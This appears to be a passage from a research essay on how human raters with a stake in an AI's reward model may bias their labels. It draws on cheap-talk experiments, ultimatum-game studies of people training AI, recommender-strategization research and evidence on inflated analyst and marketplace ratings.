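
A level-k model sorts people by how many steps of strategic reasoning they take. Someone at level 0 is honest or trusting, and someone at each higher level chooses the best response to people one level below. Cai and Wang looked for these levels in the session with 31 rounds, and assigned a participant to a type if at least 60% of their choices fitted it.

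| Type | Sender's rule | Senders | Receiver's rule | Receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Tell the truth | 2 | Believe the message | 3 |
| Level 1 | Add 4, up to the maximum of 9 | 8 | Assume the sender did this, and correct for it | 3 |
| Level 2 | Always send 9 | 10 | Always choose 5 | 11 |
| Sophisticated | Best response to the actual receivers | 4 | Best response to the actual senders | 9 |
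| Unclassified | – | 8 | – | 6 |

The rules fitted 75% of the senders and 81% of the receivers. Only two of the 32 senders were consistently honest, so honest people can't account for all of the overcommunication. Level-1 senders contribute a great deal of it, even though they lie in nearly every state. They send 5 when the state is 1, 7 when it is 3, and 9 otherwise. A receiver who knew this rule could use the message to explain 80% of the variance in the state.

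On this account, senders reveal too much because they underestimate how much the receiver will correct for their bias. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe the message, so they see no need to exaggerate by more than the bias. Only a sender who expects a correction has a reason to jump to the highest message on the scale.

The model's fit to the data is less impressive than the table suggests. To reproduce the correlations, Cai and Wang had to guess how the unclassified participants behaved. If those participants were honest half the time and random otherwise, the model gives a correlation of 0.39 between state and message, close to the 0.38 observed in that session. Replacing the random behavior with level-1 behavior raises the correlation to 0.53. Level-2 and sophisticated senders also behave differently in only one of the five states, so they are hard to tell apart in the data.

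A model of simple mistakes fits the data about as well. In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about each other but sometimes choose badly, and they make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Cai and Wang fitted a version with one parameter for the amount of error and got a correlation of 0.33. They had to start the calculation from honest senders, because starting from random messages leads directly to babbling. Both models therefore need to start from honesty, even though few people in them remain honest.

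Hsieh and Wang tested whether people reason further when the game is easier. Their participants played the five-state game and then a three-state version.

| Type of sender | Five states | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 14% | 12% |
| Level 1 | 39% | 25% |
| Level 2 | 47% | 63% |

The correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the simpler game and 0.39 at the equivalent bias in the five-state game. Hsieh and Wang think people expect more sophisticated opponents when a game is simple. But everyone played the simpler game second, so practice may explain some of the change. If simplicity matters, raters who choose between two responses may be more strategic than raters who use a long scale.

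### Explanation two: people dislike lying

Senders may also understand the game and still prefer not to lie. In Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment, a sender could profit by misleading a receiver about which of two options paid the receiver more. Hsieh and Wang write that people lied more often when lying earned them more or cost the receiver less. Gneezy also gave people a direct choice between the same pairs of payoffs. According to Lafky and colleagues, people were less willing to take the selfish option when it required lying. This suggests that they disliked lying itself, as well as the harm it caused.

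Other experiments remove the receiver. In the standard version, a participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can catch an individual liar, and the lie harms no other participant, but many people still report low numbers. Some exaggerate without claiming the maximum. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) ran new experiments and re-analysed earlier ones from economics, psychology and sociology. They concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest, which would explain why some liars don't report the highest number.

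If raters overcommunicate because they misjudge the receiver, their labels should change once they learn how the receiver works. If they do so because they dislike lying, they should remain fairly honest even when they understand the update rule, much as in the models with a lying cost described earlier.

### Attempts to separate the explanations

#### Watching where senders look

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2006), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, recorded senders' eye movements and pupil sizes during the game. Twelve pairs of students at the California Institute of Technology played 45 rounds each, with biases of 0, 1 and 2. At the largest bias, where theory predicts babbling, the correlations between states, messages and actions were still around 0.5.

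Senders looked at their own payoffs for about twice as long as at the receiver's, and this ratio stayed about the same as the bias rose. Wang and colleagues reasoned that senders who felt guilty about costing the receiver money would look at the receiver's payoffs. At the largest bias, lies averaged 0.88 points in the rounds in which senders spent longer looking at the receiver's payoffs, compared with 0.71 in the others. Senders' pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as with stress, so Wang and colleagues took the combined evidence to mean that senders found it hard to work out how to lie, not that they felt guilty.

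Each pair stayed together for all 45 rounds, which may have encouraged honesty. In a later version, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) changed the partners between rounds and still found overcommunication. Senders tended to look at the payoffs relevant to their own level of reasoning. For example, a level-1 sender looked at the payoffs for the action equal to the state plus the bias. Wang and colleagues interpreted pupil dilation more cautiously this time, allowing that guilt could also explain it.

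These results are evidence against the idea that senders care about the receiver's earnings. They are weaker evidence about whether senders dislike lying for its own sake, because a person can dislike lying without checking what the lie would cost anyone.

#### Asking senders what they expect

Lafky and colleagues tested both explanations on the same people, 240 undergraduates in Hong Kong. In their main game, the state is Blue or Green, and the sender can say "Blue", "Green" or "either Blue or Green". In state Blue, both players want the same action. In state Green, the sender earns 10 points if the receiver learns the truth, 30 if the receiver wrongly believes the state is Blue, and 50 if the receiver takes a safe action. In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver learns nothing and always takes the safe action, which also earns the receiver 50 points. Receivers in the main treatment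 averaged 57.6 points, so the senders overcommunicated.

In this treatment, 160 of the participants played in teams of two. Before choosing, each teammate wrote down what the other side would probably do, which choice the team should make, and why. The computer then randomly picked one teammate's choice to carry out, so each had a reason to give the other good advice.

Only 7% of senders' answers matched the equilibrium belief that receivers would ignore the message. The most common belief, at 42%, was that receivers would take it literally. Senders chose the most profitable message given their beliefs 85% of the time. They mentioned payoffs in 95% of their written explanations, and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in only 6%.

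Of the true messages, 93% were also the most profitable given the sender's beliefs, which limits what the experiment can show about honesty. For example, a sender in state Green who expects to be believed does best by saying "either", which is true and likely to produce the safe action. This sender would say "either" whether or not they disliked lying.

In state Green, senders falsely said "Blue" 43% of the time. Given the senders' own stated beliefs, more than half of these lies were less profitable than another message. People who strongly dislike lying would be unlikely to lie when they expected another message to earn them more.

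Lafky and colleagues also had every participant report the lower of two dice, and paid more for higher reports. In the main treatment, 28% of reports were true, 14% were partial lies and 58% were lies that claimed the maximum. As a group, participants who were honest about the dice had sent true messages 89% of the time, compared with 75% for those who lied. Half of this difference came from saying "either", and only that half was statistically significant on its own. At the individual level, the relationship was positive but not statistically significant. With only 78 senders and two messages from each, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

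Concern for others seems to have had little effect on how often senders told the truth. Before each round, senders learned whether it would count towards the receivers' pay. They sent true messages in 81% of the rounds that counted and 79% of those that didn't.

Overall, the evidence favours limited reasoning as the main cause of overcommunication in these games. People also dislike lying, to varying degrees, but this seems to make them avoid outright falsehoods more than volunteer the truth. A rater with this attitude might mark two responses as equal when one is clearly better, instead of choosing the worse one. Such a label can still be informative, as "either" was in the Hong Kong game. Senders said "either" mostly in state Green, so a receiver who knew this could have inferred the state correctly 92% of the time.

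### Two senders with different interests

The earlier section on many raters described Battaglini's idea of relying on each expert only where that expert has nothing to gain. Lai, Lim and Wang (2011), in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, built a small game to test it. The state has two parts, left or right and up or down. Two senders see both parts and send recommendations at the same time. The receiver then chooses a two-part action. When the state is left and up, the payoffs are as follows.

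| Action | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Right, up | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Left, down | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, down | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Neither sender has the same favourite action as the receiver. But suppose the receiver listens to sender 1 only about left and right, and to sender 2 only about up and down. If sender 2 is honest, sender 1 gets 20 by saying "left" and 0 by saying "right". Sender 1 would prefer "left, down" but cannot influence the choice between up and down. Sender 2 faces the same kind of choice, so both tell the truth.

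Receivers identified the state significantly more often in this game, with two senders, than with one. Each sender was honest about the part where their interests matched the receiver's, and chose what to say about the other part almost at random. When the two recommendations conflicted, receivers generally worked out which sender to believe about each part. With one sender, senders revealed about as much as the equilibrium predicts, so overcommunication doesn't appear in every cheap-talk game.

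The scheme worked less well when Lai and colleagues removed one of the four states. The two senders' combined messages could then describe a state that didn't exist, and the receiver had to guess who had lied. Receivers never responded to this contradiction as the fully honest equilibrium requires, and they learned the true state less often. Some senders told the truth regardless. The final version of the study, *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015), reports that how much information senders convey also depends on how many messages are available and on whether each sender shares the receiver's interest on some dimension.

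The laboratory receivers had an advantage that developers usually lack, because the payoff table told them exactly where each sender's interests lay.

### How far the results apply to raters

The participants in these studies were students, mostly at selective universities, who might be quicker than most people to see a strategic opportunity. The stakes were small but immediate. In Cai and Wang's long session, 50 points were worth a dollar, so a sender gained about $1.40 by moving the action from 4 below their ideal to their ideal. A financial adviser may have far more at stake in total, but a single label among many thousands changes the adviser's future income too little to notice. The experiments therefore probably gave people a stronger incentive to lie in each message than raters have in each label.

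The experimenters also told both players the bias. A developer usually doesn't know a rater's bias, and a rater who thinks nobody suspects a bias may expect the developer to correct less for it. That rater would then find the level-1 strategy of adding the bias more attractive than going to the top of the scale. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

In Cai and Wang's long session, adding the bias earned senders about 46 points on average, compared with 50 for the best available strategy, because many receivers did not believe them. But adding the bias is the best strategy against a reward model that takes scores at face value. A rater needs only one step of reasoning to find it, and more sophisticated raters would choose it too.

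Raters may not become more strategic than laboratory senders, even though they submit thousands of labels and a laboratory session has only a few dozen messages. Laboratory senders saw the receiver's action after every round, and in Cai and Wang's experiment they still did not learn to babble. A rater normally never sees how a label changed the model, so raters may learn less about the model from thousands of labels than senders learn about the receiver from 31 rounds with feedback. Blume's participants learned after seeing how other pairs had played, and raters who compare notes in an online forum would be in a similar position.

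It is also unclear how well a dislike of lying carries over to raters. The dice experiments suggest that it doesn't require a human victim, so it may extend to labels that only a machine will read. But a sender who sees a 3 and reports a 7 knows that he is lying, while a rater who gives a 7 to a response that seems to deserve a 6 can easily believe the score is fair. Any reluctance to lie would therefore probably restrain raters more when they report whether a program runs than when they judge tone or helpfulness.

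## Experiments in which people know they are training a learner

The receivers in those laboratory games were people. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied what people do when they believe an AI will learn from their choices. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

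### Paying to make an AI fairer

Treiman and colleagues recruited participants online and made all of them responders. Each participant saw 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. At the end, they paid each participant 5% of what that participant had earned in one randomly chosen round.

In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would encounter in a later session, where the bonus would rise to 15%. The 103 people in the control group heard nothing about training. In the second experiment, 127 people trained an AI for themselves, 107 trained one that only other participants would encounter, and 101 were in the control group.

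People who thought they were training an AI accepted fewer unfair offers. The reported test statistics imply the following gaps from the control group, in standard deviations.

| Group | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, AI for oneself | 0.36 lower | No clear difference |
| Experiment 2, AI for oneself | 0.62 lower | 0.47 lower |
| Experiment 2, AI for others | 0.69 lower | 0.29 lower |

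The gap for fair offers in the second experiment came mostly from offers of $4, the lowest in that category. Participants treated offers from the AI and offers from people the same way.

Rejecting an offer costs money, so it isn't cheap talk. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents of expected bonus compared with someone who accepted everything. People who trained an AI for themselves could earn this back if, at the higher bonus rate, the AI offered them about 33 cents more on average. Those who trained an AI for others could not earn it back, yet the two groups rejected unfair offers equally often. People who will pay to change what an AI learns would presumably also shade labels, which costs a rater nothing.

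The training groups saw a picture of a webcam on every round, as a reminder that an AI would learn from their choices. This is a weakness of the experiment, because the picture may also have made them feel watched, and people who feel watched may behave more fairly whether or not an AI is learning from them.

### A habit that outlasted the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the ultimatum game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People changed their choices to make an AI proposer fairer, whether or not they stood to benefit. When the researchers invited them to play again and told them their responses would not be used for training, those who had previously trained an AI still rejected more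 unfair offers than they otherwise would have. Treiman and colleagues concluded that the new behaviour had become a habit.

This finding complicates the test for strategic raters suggested at the start, in which the developer tells raters that their labels will be discarded and sees whether they rate differently. Raters who had slanted their labels for weeks might continue out of habit, and the developer would wrongly conclude that they had no stake in the outcome. It would be safer to compare two groups of new raters and tell only one group that the developer will use their labels.

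### Strategy, norm or teaching

The shift towards fairness has several possible causes. People may want to earn more from the AI later. They may care how the AI behaves, even towards strangers. Or the mention of training may prompt them to act as they think they should, without considering what the AI will learn.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, changed the game to reverse the financial incentive. In three experiments, some participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. To earn as much as possible, participants should have accepted unfair offers, which would have paid them immediately and taught the AI to accept the low offers they made later. They rejected unfair offers instead.

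The next table sets out what each motive predicts.

| Motive | AI proposer that only others will meet | AI responder that the participant will meet | After the training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | No change | Accept unfair offers | Back to normal |
| A wish for the AI to uphold fairness | Reject more | Reject unfair offers | Back to normal, unless a habit has formed |
| A norm or gut reaction | Reject more | Reject unfair offers | May continue |
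| What people did | Rejected more | Rejected unfair offers | Change continued |

The results are strong evidence that participants' own earnings were not their main motive, but they don't distinguish between the other two motives. Treiman and colleagues interpret the 2025 result as a sign that people relied more on intuition than deliberation. Kool had said of the earlier experiments that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences", and the researchers had not asked participants about their motives. Participants may also have helped strangers in the hope that strangers were training a fair AI for them. The 2023 paper suggests testing this by removing the later session.

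If participants reject low offers because they want the AI to uphold fairness, whether this distorts their feedback depends on what the developer wants to know, as with Coyne's three roles for raters. Their wish would be a bias in Crawford and Sobel's sense if the developer wanted to know which offers people normally accept, because they want the AI to learn a higher threshold than the true one. If the developer instead wanted to know which offers people consider fair, the same rejections would be good teaching, because a person who grudgingly accepts $3 when no AI is learning from them hides their opinion of the offer.

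If a norm or gut reaction is the cause, raters don't respond to the learner's update rule, and the theory of the strategic rater doesn't describe them. Their labels would still be biased, but a developer could correct the bias more easily because these raters wouldn't exaggerate more each time the rule changed.

On either account, people responded more to principle than to profit, at least when the profit was a few cents. This suggests that a contractor with political convictions is more likely to bias labels than a financial adviser who worries about future competition. It also suggests that pooling labels won't remove the bias, since people who share a norm will bias their labels in the same direction. But fairness is only one motive people bring to training. Treiman and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught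 it to write racist and sexist posts, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### Listeners who know what a recommender tracks

Treiman and colleagues never told participants how the AI would learn. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave people some of this information and measured how it changed their behaviour. They built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs, and recruited 750 people online. They excluded people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme results, which left 657. Everyone listened to music for two five-minute sessions.

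At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that the system would recommend music to them at the end. They told the others that it was being used to study what people in general like. Before the second session, the researchers divided the participants again, into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long people spent on each song. They told the third group nothing about how the algorithm learned. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so the groups differed only in what they believed about the algorithm.

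| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips in the first 5 seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that likes count, compared with told nothing | 2.9 more | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Told that listening time counts, compared with told nothing | 3.0 fewer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Expecting recommendations, compared with not expecting them | 3.6 more | 3.0 more | 6.9 more |

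People who believed that likes counted pressed the two buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people who believed that listening time counted. Those who expected recommendations also spent about 18% less time on each song, apparently so that they could rate more songs. People who believed that listening time counted seemed to vary it more from song to song, but the difference could have been due to chance.

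Two findings suggest that participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. First, people who read the instructions about listening time pressed "like" and "dislike" less often, even though the instructions didn't mention likes. They seem to have already believed that music services track these buttons, and to have used them less once they learned that listening time mattered more. Second, participants' other clicks rose when recommendations were at stake, and Cen and colleagues note that nobody had told them the player recorded those clicks.

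One result fits the strategic model less well. Listeners who expect recommendations have more reason to care what the algorithm tracks, so telling them should have changed their behavior more. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. People who had been told only that the system was studying general tastes adapted to the rule about as much. Perhaps they cared about that study too, or perhaps people who learn which behavior a system tracks use it to communicate as a matter of course.

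Pressing "like" more often isn't necessarily a misreport, either. A listener and a music service both want good recommendations, so the bias is close to zero, and extra likes for songs the listener enjoys only add information.

#### What listeners say they do elsewhere

Some participants described sending false signals. One hated a Blink-182 song that came up in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others said they withhold likes from songs they enjoy because they don't want a feed full of similar ones. These people understand that a label affects more than the item it is attached to, which is also true of labels for a reward model.

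The thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song was false as a report of enjoyment but accurate as a request for more songs of that kind, so whether it was a lie depends on what the button means. A system that treats likes as requests would have correctly learned that the user wanted more such songs.

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them on the platforms they normally use. About 47% of the answers clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and 25% were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate runs, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The examples in the question and the experiment just before it may also have prompted people to recall or imagine such behaviour. Even so, the detail in many answers strongly suggests that the behaviour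 is not rare. Some people said they keep several accounts for different moods, and others said they browse privately so that an idle search won't affect what they see later.

### How well raters can follow the learner's model

To steer a learner, a rater has to know what the learner will infer from a label. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this ability by trying to get people to choose as a given preference model predicts. A preference model is the learner's assumption about how a rater's private rewards turn into choices.

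Participants watched pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid and said which they preferred. They already knew the scoring rules. In one of the researchers' illustrations, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50.

The partial return model of preferences assumes that people compare the points collected along each route, while the regret model assumes that they compare how far each route falls short of the best possible decisions. Suppose two routes of three moves start from the same place. The first collects a coin but ends six moves from the destination, while the second collects nothing and ends two moves away. The first has −2 points so far and the second −3, so partial return favours the first. But the best possible final score is 42 after the first route and 45 after the second, so regret favours the second. A learner that assumes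 the wrong model would therefore misinterpret the person's choice, even if the person chose honestly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways to influence people's labels. They showed some people the relevant number for each route without telling them to use it. They trained others to calculate the number and gave them feedback on practice pairs. In a variation, people trained on the delivery game and then labeled routes in a new game with a spaceship and different scoring. Finally, the researchers changed only the wording of the question, for example from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The table shows the share of labels that agreed with the intended model, first in the control group and then in the treatment group.

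| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Number shown on screen | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| New wording only | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Each group in the first row had about 40 people, but those in the other rows had only nine or ten. The significance tests treat the labels as independent, although each person gave about 50 of them, so one or two unusual participants could have considerably affected the results of the smaller experiments.

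People learned to apply partial return, which only requires adding up points, and still applied it in an unfamiliar game. Regret also requires working out the best continuation of each route, and training in it had no effect on labels in the new game. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, and they rated their own skill lower. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already chose roughly as the regret model assumes.

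Trained raters followed a rule even when they only partly agreed with it. People who learned partial return in the delivery game applied it in about three quarters of their labels, but their average agreement with it was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for regret. A developer's instructions can evidently override some of a rater's own judgment, so they might also reduce the influence of a rater's stake. However, a rater with a stake would have a reason to resist the instructions, and none of these participants did.

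Labels that fit the assumed model better didn't always produce a better reward model. In the delivery game, labels from people trained in partial return led to worse results than the control group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right rewards from partial-return choices.

#### From a preference model to an update rule

A preference model connects rewards to labels, while an update rule determines how far a label moves the learner's estimates. Participants also tried to apply the model rather than exploit it, so the experiment measured how closely they followed it. But the results give some idea of how much calculation to expect from a rater.

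The simplest kind of steering requires almost no knowledge. A rater needs to know only that choosing a response, or giving it a higher number, raises its reward. Cen and colleagues' participants clearly had knowledge of this sort, and a single sentence of instruction changed how they used it.

It is harder to steer the learner precisely. The rater described earlier, who aims for a particular gap in the Bradley–Terry scores, has to know the log-odds formula, estimate how others will vote and keep track of their own votes over many pairs. This is at least as demanding as judging by regret, which trained people couldn't carry over to a new game. So it seems reasonable to model raters as knowing which way a label moves the learner but not how far. Such raters would add something to their scores, or always vote for the side they favour, but would rarely calculate the best amount to add.

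Participants who saw the relevant number on screen used it without being asked, so a rating tool that displayed the current reward, or predicted how a label would change it, would make exact steering much easier by doing the calculation for raters.

### When the rater is trying to teach

Many raters probably want the learner to succeed. If so, their bias is zero, but their labels may still differ from their plain opinions, because a good teacher chooses examples for what they convey to the learner. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a learner should allow for this when it doesn't know if a person is teaching.

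In one example, a robot watches someone walk and tries to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the two possibilities and then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that the person isn't teaching, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3. A robot that expects teaching concludes that grass is certainly forbidden. The average squared errors of these beliefs are as follows.

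| | Person is teaching | Person is not teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 0 | 0.250 |
| Literal robot | 0.056 | 0.167 |

A robot that learned nothing and kept its initial belief would also have an error of 0.250. So a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching does no better than if it had learned nothing. Taking a teacher's choices literally adds little error, because they are clear even to a literal robot.

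Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds in every game in which the person and the robot have the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. With a teacher, the robot that expects teaching does at least as well as the literal robot, because its strategy is the best response to teaching.
2. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as someone who isn't teaching, because the teacher chooses actions that help a literal robot.
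3. With someone who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as the other, because its strategy is the best response to that person.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore always does at least as well as a robot that wrongly expects teaching.

#### A test on human teachers

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved across a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only from their own moves. Others also earned the points that a second person scored after watching them. These teachers often crossed several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show which were safe.

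As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot when both had teachers, although that difference could have been due to chance. With simulated teachers, the robot that expected teaching did better, but those teachers followed its model exactly.

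Real teachers varied, and the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The robot that expected teaching was still more accurate than the literal robot in the simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

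Giving the robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for working out what the behaviour means. In terms of ratings, suppose three bad responses get two low labels and one middle, while six good responses get two middle labels and four high. The learner starts out believing that good and bad responses are equally common.

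One model has the label frequencies exactly right, with good responses getting "middle" a third of the time. A learner using this model gives a response labeled "middle" an even chance of being good, because a third of bad responses get that label too. Another model wrongly has good responses getting "middle" two thirds of the time. It fits the labels less well, but a learner using it gives a response labeled "middle" a 2/3 chance of being good, which is correct in these data. The model's error about raters happens to offset the learner's error about how common good responses are. A developer who tests a model of raters only by how well it predicts their labels could therefore choose the one that leads to less accurate judgments of the responses.

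#### Literal reading when interests differ

The second step of the proof fails when the rater is biased, because an action that is better for the rater may be worse for the learner. In the uniform game, suppose that some raters are honest and the others add 0.25 to their labels. If the learner takes an exaggerating rater's labels literally, its average loss is 0.052, as calculated earlier. If it subtracts 0.25 from an honest rater's labels and replaces any negative result with 0, its average loss is the same. Reading labels literally therefore no longer has an advantage.

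If the learner must subtract 0.25 from every rater's labels or from none, the correction helps only when more than about 53% of raters exaggerate, because correcting an exaggerating rater's labels still leaves a loss of 0.005. A developer without good evidence that most raters lean the same way would do better to take the labels literally. This calculation also leaves out the exaggeration race that a correction can start.

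### Varying the stake by degrees

Crawford and Sobel's central prediction is that labels carry less information as the bias grows. Testing it would require varying how much raters have at stake in what a reward model learns. The experiments above compared at most two levels of stake.

| Study | Participants' stake | What they knew about the learner | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treiman and colleagues (2023) | A few cents, for themselves or for others | That it would learn from their choices | Larger stakes and a known update rule |
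| Cen and colleagues | Personal recommendations or none | Which signals it would weigh more | Interests opposed to the learner's |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | None in what the learner would conclude | In some groups, how to choose as it assumes | Whether people would use the knowledge to steer it |
| Milli and Dragan | A bonus shared with the learner | That another person would watch and learn | Any conflict of interest |

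Cen and colleagues' data come closest to comparing people who had different amounts to gain from influencing the algorithm. Expecting recommendations led people who used music services more than once a week to press "like" or "dislike" 4.7 more times, compared with 1.5 more times for everyone else. People with more to gain seem to have done more to influence the algorithm. But the researchers didn't assign these habits at random, and frequent users may simply have been more comfortable with the buttons.

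Treiman and colleagues proposed raising the bonus in steps to find when people stop giving up money to make an AI fair. In earlier ultimatum experiments, people accepted more unfair offers when more money was at stake. The proposed experiment would measure how much people value fairness, but not how much information their labels lose as their interests move away from the developer's.

A direct test could use the payoffs of the uniform game. Raters would score responses of known quality and earn more the closer the learned reward came to the true quality plus b, with b set at random to 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30. One group would know that the learned reward equals their label. If they are strategic, their labels should rise by b and remain informative below the top of the scale. Another group would face a learner that responds to each label as Crawford and Sobel's receiver does, and the explained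 share should fall as b rises, reaching zero at 0.30. Each rater should face only one value of b, because the habits that Treiman and colleagues found could carry over from one value to the next.

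## Ratings in deployed systems, and how a rater's bias is measured

People with a stake in the outcome also rate things outside the laboratory, and later events sometimes show how accurate their ratings were. Stock analysts, a well-studied case, work for brokerage firms and rate companies' shares on a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Buy ratings bring in more trading commissions and please the companies that analysts rely on for information. Affiliated analysts, whose bank also helps the company sell new shares or bonds, have a further reason to be positive.

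### Stock analysts and their two audiences

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, compared how large and small traders on the New York Stock Exchange responded to these ratings. Their working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), gives more detail. Fewer than 5% of 121,130 recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale from 1 ("strong sell") to 5 ("strong buy"), unaffiliated analysts' ratings averaged 3.76, and affiliated analysts' ratings averaged about a quarter of a point higher.

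The researchers assumed that trades under $20,000 came from individuals and trades over $50,000 from institutions. The next table shows how each group responded to unaffiliated analysts.

| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders in effect moved each rating down one level, and they discounted positive ratings further when the analyst was affiliated. Small traders acted like a learner that takes ratings at face value, and they trusted affiliated analysts' positive ratings as much as anyone else's. They may not have known which analysts were affiliated, but that doesn't explain why they didn't discount ratings in general, when almost none were negative.

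Investors who took the ratings literally would have done better to ignore them. Over one year, a portfolio that followed unaffiliated analysts' ratings exactly did 4.5% worse than the market, and one that followed affiliated analysts' ratings did 17.8% worse. Buying only on "strong buy" and selling on every other rating reduced these shortfalls to 2.5% and 3.9%. Malmendier and Shanthikumar also cite work by Brad Barber and colleagues, in which investors could profit by buying the most highly rated shares and betting against the lowest rated. Investors could therefore still learn which shares were better by comparing their ratings, as the theory of comparative cheap talk predicts when a sender exaggerates everything.

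Analysts may choose to cover companies they sincerely admire, so these results don't show that they exaggerate on purpose. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, tested this by comparing analysts' ratings with their earnings forecasts, which managers like to beat. A sincere optimist would give a high rating and a high forecast, while an analyst trying to please managers would give a high rating and a low forecast.

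Among affiliated analysts, those with the most positive ratings made the most negative forecasts, which is strong evidence that they distorted their advice strategically. Unaffiliated analysts showed no such pattern on average, but this doesn't rule out strategic distortion, since sincere beliefs can hide a weaker strategic motive. By two measures of individual behavior, between 44% and 76% of unaffiliated analysts did so too. The tendency persisted over time, so an analyst's past record helped predict how trustworthy their later advice would be.

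### Marketplace scores that crowd at the top

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' ratings of sellers rose over time in five online marketplaces. The paper's 2020 draft looks closely at one of them, where employers hire freelancers for remote work. The share of jobs there with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% at the start of 2007 to 85% in 2016.

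Better work could explain some of this rise, so Filippas and colleagues compared the scores with employers' written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The researchers trained a model to predict scores from the text of early comments, then used it to estimate the scores employers who wrote the later comments would have given under the old standards. They concluded that more than half of the rise came from lower standards.

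For a while, the marketplace also asked employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave more than four stars. The next table shows, for each private answer, how often employers gave a public score above 4.75.

| Private answer: would you hire again? | Share of employers | Gave a top public score |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
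| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

We can use these figures to estimate how much information remained in the public score. Without seeing the score, a reader would expect 15% of employers to be unwilling to hire the freelancer again. The figure is 5% for jobs with a top score and 57% for the rest. Whether the score was in the top band explains about a third of the variance in whether employers were willing to rehire. Most of this information comes from the rarer lower scores, and the score tells a reader very little when choosing among freelancers with top scores.

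The scores also became less informative. Assuming the spread of ability stayed the same, Filippas and colleagues estimated that differences between freelancers accounted for 68% of the variance in scores in 2007 but only 30% in 2016. As in the exaggeration race described earlier, readers can't correct for inflation once good and excellent work both get the top score.

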